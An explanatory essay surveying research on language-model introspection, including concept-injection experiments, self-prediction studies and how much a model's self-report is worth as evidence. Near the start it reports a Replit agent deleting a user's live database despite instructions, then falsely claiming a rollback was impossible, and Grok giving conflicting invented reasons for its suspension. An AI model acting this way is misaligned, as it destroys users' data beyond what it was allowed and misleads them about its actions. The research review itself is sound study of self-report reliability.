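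Reasoning text can therefore be evidence that a model considered a shortcut, especially if the shortcut also appears in its work. When a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, the text can also be evidence of the main steps that led to the answer. It can't rule out other reasons for the answer, and a summary of the reasoning is weaker evidence on all of these points.

### Two false accounts in public

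In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had instructed it to make no changes. It then wrote that he couldn't restore the data because a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, which proved the statement false. The agent also wrote that it had deleted the database because it panicked. No output could confirm that explanation, because people often describe panic when they write about such accidents, and a model trained on their writing could produce the word whatever had happened inside it.

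The following month, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When the account returned, users asked Grok why it had been suspended and got several conflicting answers. Grok attributed the suspension to its statements about Gaza in one answer, and to a technical fault or a rule on hateful conduct in others. Musk wrote that the suspension had been a mistake and that Grok didn't know the reason.

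In *Why It's a Mistake to Ask Chatbots About Their Mistakes* (2025), the journalist Benj Edwards used both cases to argue that a chatbot has no special knowledge of the system around it. Claude's hidden states contained the computation that it misdescribed, but the reason for Grok's suspension was a decision or an error at X, made after the model's training. Grok could have got this information only from text that someone supplied or a search returned. Even white-box access to Grok would not have revealed why X had suspended the account.

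## Planted concepts as a test of self-report

To check Claude's explanation of a sum, researchers first had to trace how it had added the numbers, and they couldn't see all of the computation. They can avoid this step by putting a state into the model and then asking the model about it. Lindsey (2026) tried this on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The best two, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, detected and named a planted concept about 20% of the time. Later studies have tried to find out what the models were detecting, and whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out.

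### Concept injection

To plant the concept "bread", Lindsey sent Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the hidden state at one layer just before the answer. Subtracting the average state for the same prompt with other words left a list of numbers, v, that mostly represents bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey added it to the hidden states h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. In the new conversation, researchers tell Claude that they can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injection starts just before that question and continues through the answer. The prompt is identical with and without an injection, so Claude can't use its text to tell whether there was one or what it was about.

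An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. Without the requirement on order, Claude could write "bread", read the word back and conclude that something had put it there. Something like this happened in one answer, where Claude wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a denial, then wrote "wait, that's odd" and changed its answer to yes.

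### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey calls a model introspectively aware of a state if its description meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding, in the sense of the previous section: the state helped to cause the description.
- Internality: this influence runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

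The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a network so that it tends to output "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The network can naturally begin its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" a likely next word. The network can therefore produce a true report without any knowledge of its own state.

This is why Lindsey asks Claude whether it detects anything at all. Injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely. Lindsey treats a correct "yes" as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, but does not claim to have found one.

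### Hits, false alarms and controls

The 20% success rate applies to the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the best injection strength. The other Claude models did worse. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms, as did the base models. No base model succeeded more often than it raised a false alarm.

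Claude failed most trials. When the injection was weak, it usually reported nothing, and sometimes the concept affected the denial itself, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was very strong, Claude talked about the concept as if it were real or produced garbled text.

An injection might make Claude more likely to say yes. To check, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude did not say yes more often. An injection might also make Claude more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect it would be an easy way to do so. Lindsey therefore told Claude that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. The success rate was still 18%.

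In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey planted "bread" in the hidden states of the earlier sentence, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Planting a random word was less effective, and planting "bread" after the forced answer had no similar effect. Whether Claude said it had meant the word therefore depended on its earlier hidden states, although the reason it gave was false.

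### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model could detect the content of an injection, we would expect its wrong answers to be related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

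Naming the concept also seems to involve a different process from detecting the injection. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at a later layer. With the injection at layer 35, correct names appeared after about 43 words of the answer and wrong ones after about 12. These results suggest that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection then pushes it towards the right word.

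Their controls gave a less clear result than Lindsey's. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. This did not happen at layer 30, but after a strong injection there, Qwen still claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It also agreed 16% of the time that someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, Qwen said yes more often when asked about its own injection than when asked any of the control questions, so a bias towards "yes" explains only some of the detections.

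Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials of Lindsey's experiment. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions asked them to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. The researchers couldn't test Claude Opus because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

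Singh and colleagues also argue that better accuracy wouldn't settle whether the fourth criterion is met. A rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is longer than some threshold would reliably detect strong injections without representing anything about itself. Researchers have to look inside the model to rule out such a mechanism.

### The components behind a report

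In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues did this with 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found late features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "No" by default. Hundreds of thousands of earlier features each respond to a disturbance in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers left the injection in place but reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

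They also tested whether some concepts merely happen to point in a "yes" direction. If so, an injection and its exact opposite could never both trigger a detection. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two, as well as the opposite of that difference. Both injections triggered a detection in 23.3% of cases.

The gates barely work this way in the base model, which claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after the direct preference optimisation stage. Post-training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter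 Qwen model usually denied injections that were clearly visible in its middle layers. Adding to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Like the tracing of Claude's addition, the Gemma study relied on a substitute for parts of the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the real attention components of three smaller models. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model which position, if any, had changed. The models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. A group of 32 attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two later heads helped determine which position it named. When the researchers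 redirected those later heads to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead.

These interventions are strong evidence that some reports are grounded and internal, but the task may be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one had been changed. The model was right 89.6% of the time, and a linear probe on its hidden state was right 99.1% of the time. Even on a network with random weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Almost any method of reading the hidden state can detect an injection this large, so a model can find it without a general ability to inspect its own computation.

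An ordinary computation, such as adding 36 and 59, also leaves no disturbance to detect. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* reports one link between the two cases: in fine-tuned models, components that detect anomalies also help to report signals that arise inside the model itself. (The 2026 paper does not claim that models have this ability without fine-tuning.)

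### Comparison with a second model

Behavioural studies test whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider can't get. Accuracy alone can't show this. If a model predicts that it would answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it will be right, but so would anyone who knows the capital. The key control is a second model that receives the same evidence about the first. If the second model predicts the first model's answers equally well, the first model's success is no reason to think it used its own internal states.

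Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Looking Inward* with models that are now outdated. They asked each model about a property of an answer it would give, such as the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 facts of this kind about itself, and fine-tuned other models on the same kind of facts about that model.

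| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model was better than the other at predicting its own behaviour, so greater general capability can't explain the advantage. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

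Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out "Fuji" and later ones picking the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review, which they can't work out before writing the first token. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

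Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that the second model must also resemble the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's statements about its own preferences correlate at 0.20 with its real preferences and at 0.10 with those of an unrelated model. If they also correlate at 0.20 with the preferences of a twin, trained in the same way from a different random start, the statements may reflect only what the two twins have in common, rather than self-knowledge.

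Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including such twins. They used sentence pairs like those in Hu and Levy's earlier work, and measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability and which it preferred when asked. A model's answers matched its own probabilities only weakly, with correlations of at most 0.25. The correlations were only about 0.03 lower with the probabilities of unrelated models, and not significantly different with those of twins. After accounting for similarity between models, they found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

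A twin is a poor control when the two models agree on nearly everything, because real self-access would then make little difference. Song and colleagues therefore left out sentence pairs on which almost all the models agreed, and ran a second experiment that included random strings of words. They still found no privileged access. They acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not fine-tune any model to predict itself.

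More recent results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. It found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do next, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models all came from different families, so the result could partly reflect the similarity that Song and colleagues warn about.

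*Would this change your answer?*, also from 2026, trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* tested twelve models from six companies and laboratories on nine benchmarks. It concluded that what models say about their own behaviour is generic, and found no sign that more capable models do better.

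The evidence for privileged access is therefore strongest when models are trained to predict their own short answers. But self-simulation could explain even these results, and a model can simulate its next answer without representing any fact about its own workings.

### Ratings that disturb what they measure

Researchers also ask models to rate their states with numbers, for example in assessments of model welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings on eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes to read four states from the activations: happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning. They take no position on whether models experience anything, and the probes may measure the mood a text expresses.

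Each model took part in 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate one of the states from 0 to 9, then removed the question so it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They read the probe twice, once over the model's last response before the question and once at the start of its answer.

Asking the model about its feelings shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without the question. Asking about the length of its last response shifted it just as much, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings.

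The ratings mostly followed the state after the question. Where there was a clear positive relationship, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings when read after the question, but only 2.0% when read before it. At 2.0%, knowing the rating would make an estimate of the earlier state only about 1% more precise. The later reading may partly reflect the number the model is about to give, since both come from the same pass through the network.

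Changing the activations along the probe's direction moved the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings depend on something inside the model. But they are not specific, since a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The model's self-ratings were also related nearly as closely to its ratings of the user's state as to its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models gave no better measurements of the state before the question.

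### The value of a report to an API user

Suppose a model says that it detects an injected concept. Let p be the probability of an injection before the model answers, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives

P(injection | "yes") = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to the three versions of Gemma 3 27B that Macar and colleagues measured.

| Version | Hits | False alarms | After "yes", if p was 50% | After "yes", if p was 1% |
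|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 8% |
| Base model | about 40% | 42% | 49% | 1% |

A "yes" from the base model is practically no evidence of an injection. A "yes" from the standard version looks conclusive, but its "no" is weak evidence because the model misses most injections. If the probability of an injection starts at 50%, a "no" lowers it only to 47%. With the refusal direction removed, a "no" lowers it to 28%.

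A measured false-alarm rate of 0% also doesn't prove that false alarms never happen. If the true rate for Claude Opus 4.1 were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials. With that false-alarm rate and a hit rate of 20%, a "yes" would raise the probability that a concept had been planted from 50% to 87%, but would raise it from 1% to only 6%. Lindsey measured the false-alarm rate on normal trials, and the results of Singh and colleagues suggest that it could be far higher when the prompt itself is strange.

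API users rarely have reason to suspect an injection, but the steering vectors in Claude Fable 5's original safeguards worked in much the same way. A user who suspected this could have asked the model whether it noticed anything, but would have needed hit and false-alarm rates for that model, those vectors and a similar prompt to interpret the answer. Rates for another model or prompt are a poor substitute, because adding one document raised a Qwen model's detection rate more than a hundredfold.

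Measuring these rates requires knowing when the state is present, and for a hidden state that requires access to the activations. A self-report is therefore good evidence about an internal state only after white-box tests have shown that this kind of report tracks this kind of state in that model. Until then, the user doesn't know h or f, so they can't tell whether a "yes" should make them more or less confident that the state is present, or by how much.

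Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show what a white-box test can add. They trained models to choose products for invented characters, each with hidden preferences about five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. Then they asked the models how much weight each attribute carried. Early in training, one model already chose well, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. Later in training, the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

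To find out whether the accurate descriptions were grounded, the researchers measured which trained parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for describing. In 32 pairs of models, the average similarity between the two measurements was 0.34 for models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 for the others. An API user could check accuracy by comparing a model's stated weights with its choices, but couldn't see whether the two had a common cause.

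Models can't report some of their internal states unless developers train them to. Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that ordinary training never shows a model which experts processed a token, so it can't accurately report this. Asking GPT-4 about its experts in 2023 would not have settled the argument over its varying answers. Geiping trained open models to answer such questions, checking their answers against the real routing, and the models learned to do it. A provider could do the same and publish the error rates.

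A user can check a model's predictions about its own behaviour without white-box tests. If a model predicts that it would refuse a certain request or change its answer under pressure, the user can send the request or apply the pressure and compare the result with the prediction.
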